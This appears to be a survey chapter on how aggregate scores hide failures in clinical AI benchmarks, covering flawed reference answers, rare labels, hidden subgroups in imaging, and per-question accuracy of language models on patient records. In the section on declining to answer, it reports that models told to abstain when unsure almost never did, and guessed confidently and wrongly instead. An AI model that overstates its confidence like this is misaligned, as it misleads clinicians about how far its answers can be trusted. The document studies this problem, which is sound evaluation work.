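Fourteen questions needed a figure that MedQA had left out. One asks for the cause of a patient's symptoms based on a graph of heart pressure and volume. Another 12 were ambiguous, and the original question banks had since corrected them. MedQA still has the old version of one, in which a baby has a heart murmur and the model must choose the likely cause. The corrected version adds that the baby has muscle spasms, which point to a particular genetic deletion.

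That leaves 37 confirmed errors. The other 26 apparent mistakes (41%) came from flawed questions, and dropping those questions raises o1's accuracy from 95% to 97%. But Liu and colleagues audited only the questions o1 got wrong. The model may have answered other flawed questions correctly by luck or by recognizing them from its training data, and those answers still count toward its score.

The remaining 37 questions do seem to be answerable. OpenAI's o3-mini got 49% of them right, GPT-4.5 got 41% and DeepSeek-R1 got 38%.

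Flaws like these matter more as models improve. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 94.7% on MedQA, which means it made about 67 errors. If those included all 26 flawed questions, the flawed questions would make up more than a third of its errors. Liu and colleagues don't break the flaws down by specialty, but missing figures would probably most affect subjects that rely on images or graphs.

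#### Wrong references in ClinicalBench

*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) describes a benchmark that more closely resembles emrQA, with 400 questions about 43 hospital patients. Software generated the reference answers from hospital notes, and a physician corrected 54 of the answers. The questions fall into nine categories, such as whether a condition is current or how a patient's medications changed between admissions.

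Stinard, an emergency physician, audited 120 of the questions and found problems with 78 (65%). Stinard had also built the system being tested, which could have biased the audit, but two outside physicians found similar defect rates of 61% to 64% in their own review.

The most common fault, affecting 28 questions, was that software had mislabeled conditions as present, absent or past. For instance, it labeled heart failure as past when a note included "history of heart failure", a phrase doctors generally use for a chronic condition. In the category about changes, every reference answer failed to distinguish drugs ordered during a hospital stay from drugs prescribed at discharge.

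The table compares two ways of scoring Stinard's system, which used Claude Opus 4.6. Automated scoring checks answers for keywords, while the physician's score counts only fully correct answers. The defect rates come from 241 individual ratings, so their total differs slightly from 78 out of 120.

| Category | Questions audited | Defective references | Automated accuracy | Physician's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
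| Change | 15 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Historical | 15 | 63% | 47% | 87% |
| Uncertainty | 20 | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| Current state | 15 | 57% | 47% | 67% |
| Negation | 5 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Sequence | 20 | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditional | 10 | 45% | 50% | 80% |
| Duration | 10 | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| Family history | 10 | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| All | 120 | 56% | 55% | 63% |

The overall scores from the two methods differ by only 8 points, but the methods rank the categories in almost opposite order. "Change" questions have the highest automated score and the lowest score from the physician. "Historical" questions are near the bottom by automated scoring, but the physician scored them highest. Someone who used the automated scores to find the system's weaknesses would have worked on questions about past conditions and trusted the system to track medication changes.

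In emrQA, faulty references made medication scores too low. In ClinicalBench, they could also make a score too high, because the system's answers about changes often contained the expected drug names even when the comparison was wrong. The crude keyword rule also contributed, because for some categories it accepts any answer containing a word such as "possible" or "if", without checking the answer against the reference.

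These accuracies aren't reliable estimates for all 400 questions. In eight of the nine categories, the automated score is 40% to 50% in the audited sample and 45% to 82% in the full benchmark. The sample seems to overrepresent answers that the automated scorer rejected.

#### Several reasonable next steps

A reference answer can also be correct but too narrow. In *MedUPS*, Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026) split published reports of unusual cases into stages and asked models what would come next, using what the report recorded at the following stage as the reference answer. The best model matched it in 66.7% of 500 decisions.

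Questions about what to do next had the lowest accuracy, at 58.7%, compared with 68.6% for questions about what a test or examination would find. On its face, this suggests that the model was weakest at choosing actions, which is probably the most worrying weakness in a clinical model.

Ben Shoham and colleagues then had a language model sort every failure by cause. It classified none of the failures on action questions as a clinical error. In about three-quarters of them, the tested model had proposed a defensible step that differed from the one in the report. For example, it suggested an MRI for a patient with a painless lump beside the knee. The doctors in the report did an X-ray and an ultrasound first, and an MRI later.

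Failures on the questions about findings had other causes. About four-fifths involved a detail no one could have predicted from the case so far, or a reference that didn't answer the question. Of the 500 decisions overall, roughly 165 were failures, and only 10 (2% of all decisions) were clinical errors.

That 2% is probably too low. Ben Shoham and colleagues told the sorting model not to call a failure clinical when in doubt, and no clinicians checked its work. The headline accuracy also depends on the judge, falling from 67.2% to 58.0% on the same answers when GPT-5.6 replaced the original judge. The low score on action questions is therefore a poor measure of whether the model's suggestions were safe, and a clinician would need to review the failures to find out.

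### Topic labels with suspicious counts

A breakdown by topic also depends on correct topic labels. In *Clinical QA 2.0*, Pattnayak, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on emrQA to find an answer and sort it into one of five medical categories. They write that software created the category labels by recognizing medical terms in each answer.

Their table lists 255,908 question-answer pairs about medications and 141,243 about diagnoses. These are the sizes of emrQA's medications and relations topics in the 2018 paper. If software had sorted the answers one by one, two of the five totals would be very unlikely to match those topics exactly.

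The table's counts may be wrong and the labels correct, or the labels may record which i2b2 challenge a question came from. In the second case, the model's 90.7% accuracy at sorting answers would partly measure how well it can tell one set of notes from another, which may be easy when the sets differ in layout. Pattnayak and colleagues report that the model did best on diagnoses and medications, but the "diagnoses" result may be for emrQA's relation questions, many of which ask about tests and treatments.

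## Smoking and obesity questions: rare answers inside a topic

A score for one topic is still an average, so it can hide failures just as an overall benchmark score can. Smoking is the simplest example. In the 2006 i2b2 challenge, systems read a hospital note and chose one of five labels for the patient's smoking status. More than half of the test notes contain no information about smoking, so a system can score fairly well by recognizing those notes and little else.

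### A program that finds no smokers

The test set has 104 notes. The right label for 63 of them is "unknown", because the note doesn't mention smoking. Another 16 notes are about patients who never smoked, 11 are about former smokers and 11 are about current smokers. The last 3 are labeled "smoker", which means the patient has smoked but the note doesn't make clear whether they still do.

A program that always answers "unknown" gets 63 of the 104 notes right, for an accuracy of 60.6%, without identifying a single smoker. Its precision on the "unknown" label is 63/104, or 0.606, and its recall is 1:

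F1 = (2 × 0.606 × 1) / (0.606 + 1) = 0.755

Its F1 on each of the other four labels is zero, so its macro F1 is 0.755 / 5, or about 0.15.

Real systems have a milder version of the same weakness. *Building a tobacco user registry by extracting multiple smoking behaviors* (Palmer, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier trained to help clinicians find patients who might need lung cancer screening or help quitting smoking. Its micro F1 on these notes was 0.90. The table gives its results by label, with the number of correct answers calculated from each label's recall.

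| Label | Training notes | Test notes | Correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 252 | 63 | 63 | 1.00 |
| Never smoked | 66 | 16 | 15 | 0.94 |
| Former smoker | 36 | 11 | 8 | 0.73 |
| Current smoker | 35 | 11 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Smoker, timing unstated | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0.00 |
| All | 398 | 104 | 94 | 0.90 micro, 0.67 macro |

The "unknown" notes account for two-thirds of the correct answers, and they are easy because the classifier gives that label to any note without a word stem such as "smok" or "tobac". It labeled 31 of the other 41 notes correctly (76%). Among the 25 patients who had ever smoked, it labeled 16 correctly (64%).

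In most of its mistakes, the classifier confused one kind of smoker with another. It recognized that 24 of those 25 patients had smoked at some point, which may be good enough for listing everyone with a smoking history. It's less useful for offering help with quitting, because it missed 3 of the 11 current smokers, and 5 of the 13 patients it labeled as current smokers were not.

The macro average makes the weak labels more visible, but it also gives three notes a fifth of the weight. Getting one of those three right would raise macro F1 by nearly 0.1 and accuracy by less than one point. The score of zero on these notes is weak evidence, since a system that identified such patients half the time would still miss all three in one test out of eight. The label is also hard by definition, because annotators used it when they couldn't tell whether a patient still smoked.

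### Sixteen conditions and four labels

The 2008 obesity challenge, whose labels emrQA reused, had much rarer answers. Systems labeled each of 1,237 hospital discharge summaries for obesity and 15 related conditions, such as diabetes, asthma and gout. *Recognizing obesity and comorbidities in sparse data* (2009) describes four possible labels for each condition: present, absent (the patient doesn't have it), questionable (the patient might have it) and unmentioned.

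Doctors gave the notes "textual" labels based only on what each note explicitly stated, and "intuitive" labels based also on their own judgment. In an answer published by n2c2, the successor to i2b2, one annotator explained that a textual label of obesity required a word such as "obese". For the intuitive label, the annotator also calculated the patient's body mass index. The intuitive task had no "unmentioned" label.

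Yao, Mao and Luo (2019), in *Clinical text classification with rule-based features and knowledge-guided convolutional neural networks*, give the number of test labels of each kind:

| Label | Textual task | Intuitive task |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 2,192 | 2,285 |
| Absent | 65 | 5,100 |
| Questionable | 17 | 14 |
| Unmentioned | 5,770 | Not used |

In the textual task, "absent" and "questionable" together make up 1% of the labels. Suppose a system labels every present and unmentioned condition correctly, but labels all 82 absent and questionable ones "unmentioned". Its micro F1 is 0.99, but its macro F1 is only 0.50 because it scores zero on two of the four possible labels. For this reason, i2b2 used macro F1 as the main measure and micro F1 as the secondary one.

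A set of hand-written rules by Solt and colleagues won overall. It scored 0.976 micro F1 and 0.800 macro F1 on the textual task, and 0.959 and 0.675 on the intuitive task. With three labels, a system that never identifies a questionable condition can't score above 0.667 on macro F1. The winning system barely exceeded that limit on the intuitive task, despite an accuracy of almost 96%.

A questionable diagnosis often needs a follow-up test. A system that always turns "possible heart failure" into "heart failure" or "no heart failure" removes the doctor's reason for ordering one.

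#### Fewer errors and a lower score

Macro F1 can also be misleading when someone compares conditions. On the textual task, Solt's system had these scores for acid reflux disease and depression:

| Condition | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux disease | 0.988 | 0.488 |
| Depression | 0.984 | 0.972 |

The system made about six errors on acid reflux and eight on depression, in roughly 500 notes each, but its macro F1 was half as high on acid reflux as on depression because the two conditions have different sets of labels. The depression notes use only "present" and "unmentioned", according to *Keyword-optimized template insertion for clinical note classification via prompt-based learning*. On acid reflux, a system that does very well on two labels and scores zero on two others gets a macro F1 like the 0.488 seen here. A few notes with rare labels can therefore halve the score.

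A reader who saw only the macro scores would think the system was much worse at acid reflux, while one who saw only the micro scores would miss its failure on the rare labels. Reporting each label's F1 along with the number of notes prevents both mistakes.

#### Labels with no training examples

Some labels had no training examples. The textual training notes had no case of depression labeled "absent" or "questionable", and the intuitive ones had no case of gallstones labeled "questionable". An ordinary classifier can't learn to predict a label that never appears in its training data.

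Hand-written rules can identify rare labels. Solt's system looked for a disease name together with words that express denial or doubt, so it didn't need examples of each combination. The four best systems in the challenge relied entirely on rules. Yao and colleagues later kept Solt's rules for the rare labels and trained a neural network only on the two common labels for each condition. This raised macro F1 on the intuitive task only from 0.675 to 0.677, because the network never predicted the rare labels, where the system was weakest.

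#### Rare answers that later studies leave out

Other researchers have removed rare labels. *Mining Severe Drug Hypersensitivity Reaction Cases in Pediatric Electronic Health Records* follows earlier work in ignoring the "smoker" label, which leaves 101 of the 104 test notes. Removing those three notes from Palmer and colleagues' results would raise accuracy from 90% to 93%, and macro F1 over the remaining labels from 0.67 to at least 0.83, with no change to the classifier.

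*Automated Detection of Substance-Use Status and Related Information from Clinical Text* instead merges "smoker" with "current smoker". This keeps the notes but may count a patient who quit years ago as a current smoker.

Jonnagaddala, Liaw and colleagues (2015), in *Identification and Progression of Heart Disease Risk Factors in Diabetic Patients*, removed a similar label from the 2014 heart disease data to improve their classifier's performance. Fewer than 1% of the records had that label. The system was still weak on the remaining smoking labels, with an F1 of 0.50 for current smokers compared with 0.83 overall.

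Leaving out a label with three examples is reasonable when comparing two methods, because three examples can't show which is better. But a hospital will still have patients who fit that label, and the published score doesn't reflect how well either method handles them.

### Why a patient takes a drug

The medication topic also contains both easy and hard questions. In the 2009 challenge, systems had to find each drug in a note along with its dose, frequency, mode (such as by mouth), duration and reason. The ten best systems all scored above 0.75 F1 on drug names, but no team exceeded 0.53 on durations or 0.46 on reasons.

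A later system did better on the easy fields and had the same trouble with the other two. *A cascade of classifiers for extracting medication information from discharge summaries* reports these scores on the challenge's test notes:

| Field | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 93.3 | 96.7 | 90.2 |
| Frequency | 93.2 | 95.6 | 90.8 |
| Dose | 93.1 | 96.3 | 90.2 |
| Drug name | 89.8 | 92.6 | 87.1 |
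| Duration | 51.5 | 70.6 | 40.5 |
| Reason | 47.1 | 73.4 | 34.7 |
| All fields | 86.9 | 91.6 | 82.7 |

Most of the failures were omissions. When the system gave a reason, it was right 73% of the time, but it found only about a third of the reasons in the notes. The overall F1 is still 86.9 because durations and reasons make up only about an eighth of the answers, as estimated from the recall figures.

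Two entries from the challenge data suggest why reasons are hard to find. One is from a medication list: "Flomax ( Tamsulosin ) 0.4 mg, po, qd". The dose, mode and frequency directly follow the drug's name, in standard abbreviations. The other is from a story about a patient who felt "vague chest discomfort" while talking to friends. In the next sentence, he takes nitroglycerin. To find the reason, a system has to connect a description in ordinary words with a drug in another sentence.

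Mork, Bodenreider and colleagues (2010) reached a similar conclusion in *Extracting Rx information from clinical narrative*. They found that their rules worked well enough for the simple parts of a medication order, but thought that reasons and durations would need more sophisticated methods. The teams also had little material to learn from. According to *Recognition of medication information from discharge summaries using ensembles of classifiers*, the organizers released 696 notes but had annotated only 17. Teams could annotate more themselves.

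These systems are old, and current language models are much better at connecting sentences. But a single medication score would still combine "What dose?" with "Why is the patient taking this?" A doctor checking whether a drug is still necessary needs the answer to the second question.

### Failures that no label records

In all these examples, someone had already labeled the cases on which the systems failed. Research on medical images shows what can happen when no one has labeled such cases.

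The simpler case is a disease that has a label. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about seven findings on chest X-rays. One was pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. In 432 X-rays showing pneumothorax, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B never detected it, while Lingshu-7B detected it in 67%. The two failing models often described a healthy lung in fluent detail.

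Their average scores already showed a problem, since both models got only 52% to 53% of all the questions right and guessing would give 50%. The average was more misleading for MedGemma-4B, the best model overall at 70%. The model detected 95% of atelectasis cases, in which lung tissue partially collapses, but only 38% of pneumothoraces. It also wrongly reported atelectasis in 68% of the X-rays without it.

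Kale and Bajwa could find these failures because the dataset has a label for each disease. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found a failure *within* the pneumothorax label of the same dataset. They call it hidden stratification when a label covers several kinds of case and a model does badly on one that nobody has marked.

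They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the disease than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labeled the test X-rays for drains:

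| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The model had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of the disease. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected those cases. But those patients were already being treated. The model did worse on patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

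Finding this required a label for chest drains, which the dataset lacked until someone suspected that drains mattered. A breakdown by disease, age or sex couldn't have revealed it.

Text has hidden subgroups too. Reátegui and Ratté (2018), in *Comparison of MetaMap and cTAKES for entity extraction in clinical notes*, tested two programs on notes from the obesity challenge. Both found only 6 of 21 patients with venous insufficiency, a problem with blood flow in the veins. The score by condition revealed a problem but not its cause, which was that the programs missed notes with a related term, postthrombotic syndrome. When Reátegui and Ratté added that term, MetaMap found 19 of the 21 patients and cTAKES found all of them, though about 30% of the patients each program flagged didn't have the condition.

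### Searching for the failing group

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find hidden subgroups. The first is for experts to list and label every important kind of case in advance. In a set of hip X-rays, this showed that a model with 98% sensitivity overall found only 90% of subtle fractures. But this method misses any subgroup the experts don't think of. The second is to review the model's errors, as the radiologist did with chest drains, which works only if the reviewer notices a pattern. The third is to have software look for patterns.

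This automatic search is known as slice discovery, where a slice is a group of cases that share some characteristic. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, outline the usual steps:

1. Turn each case into a list of numbers, or embedding, so that similar cases have similar numbers.
2. Sort the cases into clusters by similarity, often after simplifying the embeddings.
3. Rank the clusters by how badly the model does on them.
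4. Have a person look at the worst clusters and work out what the cases have in common.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the pneumothorax cases. Chest drains appeared in 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two groups might well have spotted the difference. The method failed on bone and joint X-rays, where its clusters barely separated the kinds of case that mattered.

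The choice of embedding may explain some of this difference. Many methods use the tested model's own embeddings, which are the numbers it computes just before it answers. If the model relies on chest drains, those numbers probably contain information about drains. But training also teaches a model to ignore details that don't help it, which *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies as a problem for clustering. Those details can still cause errors, and the embeddings may not record them.

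Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, used embeddings from a separate model that had learned to match images with text. Domino also takes the tested model's errors into account when it forms the clusters. For each case and each possible slice j, it multiplies four probabilities:

P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

Here z is the embedding, y is the correct label and ŷ is the model's prediction. The setting γ controls how much y and ŷ matter. When γ is zero, Domino groups cases only by how similar their embeddings are. At higher values, it increasingly groups cases with the same kind of error, such as missed pneumothoraces.

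To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 problems, each with a known group on which the model did badly. Domino found the group in 36% of them, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%.

#### From a cluster to an explanation

Using their own slice discovery method, Olesen and colleagues rediscovered the chest drain problem and helped explain why pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women. In one dataset, 23% of men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 15% of women. When they balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the performance difference was no longer statistically significant.

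They also found a new shortcut. The model seems to have treated heart monitor cables as a sign of disease. Among X-rays without atelectasis, the cables appeared in 95% of a sample from the worst cluster and 10% of a sample from the best. Among X-rays with atelectasis, the pattern reversed, with cables in 50% of the worst sample and 99% of the best. The researchers, not the software, identified the cables by looking at the images. They also labeled the samples themselves, although they aren't radiologists.

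People often misdescribe where a model fails. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students groups of everyday photos and asked them to describe where a model failed. The researchers then tested each description on other photos that matched it, and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 points lower than usual. Of the descriptions they could test, 73% were correct for Domino's groups, 49% for groups from another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for a random selection of the model's errors.

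Students' descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 photos in a group were correct 60% of the time, about the same as all the descriptions from the two methods, so a clear pattern wasn't a sign of a correct description. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the software tends to select photos the model got wrong. For example, it may select the few photos of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out many that it got right. The three students who looked at the same group all gave the same description only 25% of the time.

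A suspected subgroup therefore needs a test on new cases, including cases that the model gets right. To test the chest drain subgroup, a radiologist had to label the whole test set. A search that finds no subgroup is even harder to interpret. Domino missed 64% of the groups in its own tests, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give a false sense of security.

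## Language models reading patient records: accuracy question by question

No one seems to have published scores for current language models on all five emrQA topics, so it's unclear whether they would still do worse on medications than on relations. New scores might not settle this, because broken reference answers caused much of that gap and would lower a current model's medication scores too.

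Two studies from 2026 are more informative because each applied a fixed list of questions to many patients' records and reported accuracy for each question. One used breast cancer records from Finland, and the other used a US registry of heart procedures.

### Twenty-one questions about breast cancer

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* covers 183 patients who had breast cancer screening or treatment in one hospital region. The median record is about 1,800 words long, and the records typically span 14 years. An oncologist answered up to 21 questions about each patient, such as which breast had the cancer and how large the tumor was. Every answer was a number or a choice from a short list.

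Two months later, the oncologist answered the questions again without seeing the earlier answers. Of 1,927 answers, 1,685 (87.4%) were the same both times. The researchers dropped the other 242 and set aside 21 for development, which left 1,664. Dropping the inconsistent answers made the reference answers more reliable, but it probably also removed many of the hardest cases.

The researchers tested 14 open models, which a hospital can run on its own computers. Most are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Each model received the patient's whole record, one question and the answer options. A response counted as correct if it contained the reference answer and none of the wrong options. A simple program that chose whichever option appeared most often in the record got 45.4% right.

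The table shows five of the models on three of the questions:

| Model | All 21 questions | Q3: Which breast? | Q6: Drug treatment before surgery? | Q14: Progesterone receptor percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 95.1 | 100 | 98.7 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.9 | 100 | 89.3 | 95.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 94.8 | 98.8 | 85.3 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.1 | 100 | 86.7 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 | 97.6 | 10.7 | 76.1 |
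| Mean of all 14 models | | 93.7 | 62.8 | 68.3 |

The top three models in the table are within 0.3 points of each other overall. But on question 6, Qwen3-30B made 1 error in 75, while R1-Distill-Llama-70B made 11. On question 14, Qwen3-30B did worse, with 8 errors in 46 compared with 2 for R1-Distill-Llama-70B, though a difference that small could be chance.

Llama-3.1-8B got 67 of the 75 cases wrong on Question 6. Because that question makes up only 4.5% of the test, these errors lowered the model's overall accuracy by 4 points.

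The oncologist also reviewed the 78 answers that the scoring program had marked wrong for Llama-3.1-70B, the most accurate model overall at 95.3%. Fifteen were right and 15 had minor errors. The other 48, or 2.9% of all the model's answers, had errors that could affect diagnosis or treatment. No one reviewed the answers that the program had marked right, so the true share could be higher.

### Treatment before or after surgery

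Question 6 asks whether the patient received neoadjuvant therapy (drug treatment before surgery). The only permitted answers are yes and no, so guessing would get about half right. Three models did far worse. Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, Gemma-3-4B scored 9.3%, and Llama-Poro-2-8B, a model adapted for Finnish, scored 4.7%. Llama-Poro-2-8B could process only the shorter records, so it was tested on just 43 of the 75 cases.

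Scores this far below chance mean the models were making the same mistake repeatedly. Assuming Gemma-3-4B always answered yes or no, it would have scored 91% by giving the opposite answer every time.

The researchers think question 6 is hard because a model has to find the drug treatment and the operation, which may be far apart in the record, and work out which came first. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the low scores. Many breast cancer patients get drugs only after surgery, and a model that detected the drugs but didn't use the dates would wrongly answer yes for all of them. Llama-3.1-8B could evidently find treatments, since it scored 85.9% on whether patients had chemotherapy after surgery.

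The model may instead have confused "neoadjuvant" with the similar word "adjuvant", the term for treatment after surgery, which would produce the same wrong answers. Asking about "drug treatment before surgery" would help to separate the two explanations. The researchers tried a second wording of question 6, but it also used "neoadjuvant therapy".

Model size alone doesn't explain the split. Qwen3-4B has about half as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, yet it scored 86.7%.

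Question 14 asks what percentage of the tumor's cells have progesterone receptors, which helps doctors choose a treatment. Accuracy ranged from 25.0% to 95.7%. Trouble interpreting numbers, the cause the researchers suggested, can't fully explain the errors, because the models averaged 88.3% accuracy on Ki-67, the percentage of tumor cells that are dividing. They averaged 72.3% on the estrogen receptor percentage. A model may sometimes copy one receptor's percentage when asked for the other's, though no one has checked.

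### Two wordings of one question

Each question had two wordings. Most models' overall accuracy barely differed between them, but many individual answers can change even when the average doesn't. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 50.4% with one wording and 51.2% with the other, yet it gave the same answer to both for only 43.4% of questions.

The better models were much steadier. Llama-3.1-70B gave the same answer to both wordings of a question 97.3% of the time. But in 16 cases, about 1% of the total, one wording led to the right answer and the other to a clinically significant error. A doctor who asked only once wouldn't know which they had received.

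Some of the paired questions don't mean quite the same thing. In one pair, the first question asks for "the maximum diameter of the largest breast tumor" and the second is "How wide is the breast tumor?" If a patient has two tumors, the second question could reasonably have a different answer.

### A heart registry sorted by ambiguity

Hospitals send details of heart procedures to national registries, which use them to monitor the quality of care. Trained staff called abstractors answer the registries' questions using each patient's record. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, tested whether language models could do this work. They used 232 registry questions and the records of 25 patients from one medical center, for a total of 4,214 answers.

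Two certified abstractors answered the questions independently and then settled their disagreements. Before seeing any of the models' answers, they sorted the questions into six categories by how much ambiguity and clinical reasoning each involved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 the simpler ones. All four authors work for or advise Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study and supplied the abstractors.

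| Category, from least to most ambiguous | Example | Questions | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event | Did the patient get this drug at discharge? | 62 | 96.1% | 78–100% |
| Presence of a condition | Does the patient have high blood pressure? | 41 | 94.9% | 68–100% |
| Administrative | Sex | 18 | 93.7% | 48–100% |
| Laboratory or physical measurement | Hemoglobin | 10 | 90.1% | 72–100% |
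| Clinical interpretation | How frail is the patient? | 22 | 76.6% | 12–100% |
| Timing of an event | When did the patient arrive? | 4 | 62.0% | 20–88% |
| All | | 157 | 91.5% | 12–100% |

The mean of 91.5% covers only the 157 questions with at least 20 answers, and accuracy across them had a standard deviation of 13.4 points. The mean over all 232 questions was 84.0%, which implies a mean of about 68% on the 75 questions left out. Each of those applied to fewer patients, so their individual scores are imprecise, but as a group they had much lower accuracy. Counting every answer equally gives 89.6%, which is higher than 84.0% because the easier questions applied to more patients.

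Accuracy falls with each row of the table, but the last drop is based on only four questions. The system got the arrival time right for 20% of patients, the discharge time for 60%, the end of the procedure for 80% and its start for 88%. The scoring rule may have been strict here, since a time a few minutes off would count as wrong.

Accuracy also varied widely between questions within the same category. The system was right about high blood pressure and diabetes for every patient but about a past heart attack for only 68%, although all three questions ask whether a condition is present. Matheson and colleagues point out that a patient may report a heart attack that no test has confirmed. In the administrative category, where the system only has to copy information, accuracy on one question about a name was 48%.

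Using two models complicates the comparison between categories, because the stronger one answered the more complex questions. The gap might have been wider if Haiku 3.5 had answered every question.

### Ambiguous questions and missing answers

Matheson and colleagues doubt that low accuracy on ambiguous questions means the questions have no single right answer, because the abstractors agreed on about 98% of answers before discussing them. The researchers didn't record agreement for each category, but the overall figure limits how often the abstractors could have disagreed on ambiguous questions.

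The abstractors disagreed on about 84 of the 4,214 answers, or 2%. The two most ambiguous categories contain roughly 600 answers. Even if every disagreement were in those categories, the abstractors would still have agreed about 86% of the time. The models matched the final answers only 74% of the time, so human disagreement probably can't explain all of their errors.

The abstractors' high overall agreement doesn't show that they agreed on each question. Accuracy was lowest, at 12%, on why the patient came to the catheterization lab, and next lowest on arrival time. With 25 patients, these two questions have only 50 answers. The abstractors could have disagreed on all 50 and still agreed on 98% of answers overall.

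Question 12 on the Finnish records is a clearer example of a confusing definition. It asks whether the patient has metastatic disease, meaning cancer that has spread to distant parts of the body, and the choices are yes, no and unknown. The researchers define the answer as "unknown" if the record doesn't confirm distant spread. That leaves it unclear when "no" would be correct, and a model could reasonably answer "no" when a record never mentions metastases.

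Llama-3.3-70B scored 71.8% on this question, which made up less than 5% of the test but accounted for 22 of the model's 85 errors, or about a quarter.

The researchers also tried adding definitions to the prompts, but the results reported in the Finnish study may be a copying mistake, because each of the nine models has exactly the same accuracy in a separate multiple-choice test. If the results are right, Llama-3.3-70B's overall accuracy rose by only 0.1 points with the definitions, when correcting all 22 errors would have raised it by 1.3, which suggests that the definition wasn't the problem.

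#### Declining to answer

When a record doesn't contain a clear answer, a model can avoid an error by declining to answer. The models in the registry study were instructed to answer when confident and decline otherwise, but they declined only 1% of the time. Asked why each patient came to the catheterization lab, the system answered for all 25 patients and got 3 right.

The model did better when asked whether the patient would have bypass surgery after discharge. Its precision and recall imply that it declined to answer for 6 of 24 patients and was right about 17 of the other 18. An abstractor would have to look up the six missing answers but could trust most of the rest.

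Matheson and colleagues suggest that training rewards a lucky guess more than an admission of uncertainty, which would explain why models rarely decline to answer, but their study didn't test this.

### Scattered information and long records

Some answers require a model to reconcile several documents. A patient's arrival time, for example, may differ between the triage note, the ambulance crew's report and the nursing notes. Matheson and colleagues think such conflicts caused many of the errors on timing questions, but they didn't count how often the documents conflicted.

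The researchers measured how widely the information was spread in a pilot with three patients at another hospital. For each of 168 questions, the model listed every source that might contain the answer and classified each as usable or not for answering the question. Questions about medical history had an average of 89 possible sources, of which the model classified 42% as usable. Laboratory questions had an average of 25, of which it classified 79% as usable.

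The share of usable sources was strongly related to the type of question, but not to the number of sources. The content of the documents may therefore matter more than how many there are. However, the pilot recorded only whether the model indicated that it could answer, not whether its answer would have been correct.

In the main test, abstractors chose which types of document the models would see for most questions. The system received the full record for three timing questions, and its accuracy was 20% on arrival time, 60% on discharge time and 88% on the procedure's start time. A long input therefore doesn't by itself make a timing question hard.

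The Finnish researchers divided their questions into four equal groups by record length. From the shortest group to the longest, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.8%, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's fell from 61.3% to 40.6%. The accuracy of the Finnish-language Llama-Poro-2-70B fell from 92.6% to 6.2%, because the longest records contained more text than it could process.

Gemma-3-4B's accuracy rose from 67.9% on shorter records to 76.2% on longer ones, but the extra length is unlikely to have helped it. The two groups contained different patients and different mixes of questions, and the longer records may have had more questions that suited this model. The same differences could have caused some of the other models' declines.

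*EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect with discharge summaries, the reports hospitals write at the end of a patient's stay. The researchers asked 24 models multiple-choice questions about 967 patients. Average accuracy was 8.9 points lower for patients with five summaries than for patients with one. However, the two groups contained different patients, and the conversations about five summaries were longer, averaging 19 questions instead of 12. To isolate the effect of record length, researchers could add irrelevant pages to a record and ask the same questions again.

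In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), 82 of 95 models did worse on average across 87 clinical text tasks when asked to reason step by step, even though this might seem a good way to help them combine scattered facts.

### Small differences between topics

Accuracy doesn't have to vary much between topics. Kim and colleagues divided their questions into eight categories, including medications, symptoms and discharge plans. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 98.3% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points across the categories. The average standard deviation for the 14 smaller open models was 3.7 points.

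When a model is nearly always right, its accuracy can't vary much between categories. The categories also overlap, because each one describes a whole conversation. A conversation about a medication can include questions about the symptoms and outcomes that followed, so a model could score similarly in every category and still do worse on one kind of question.

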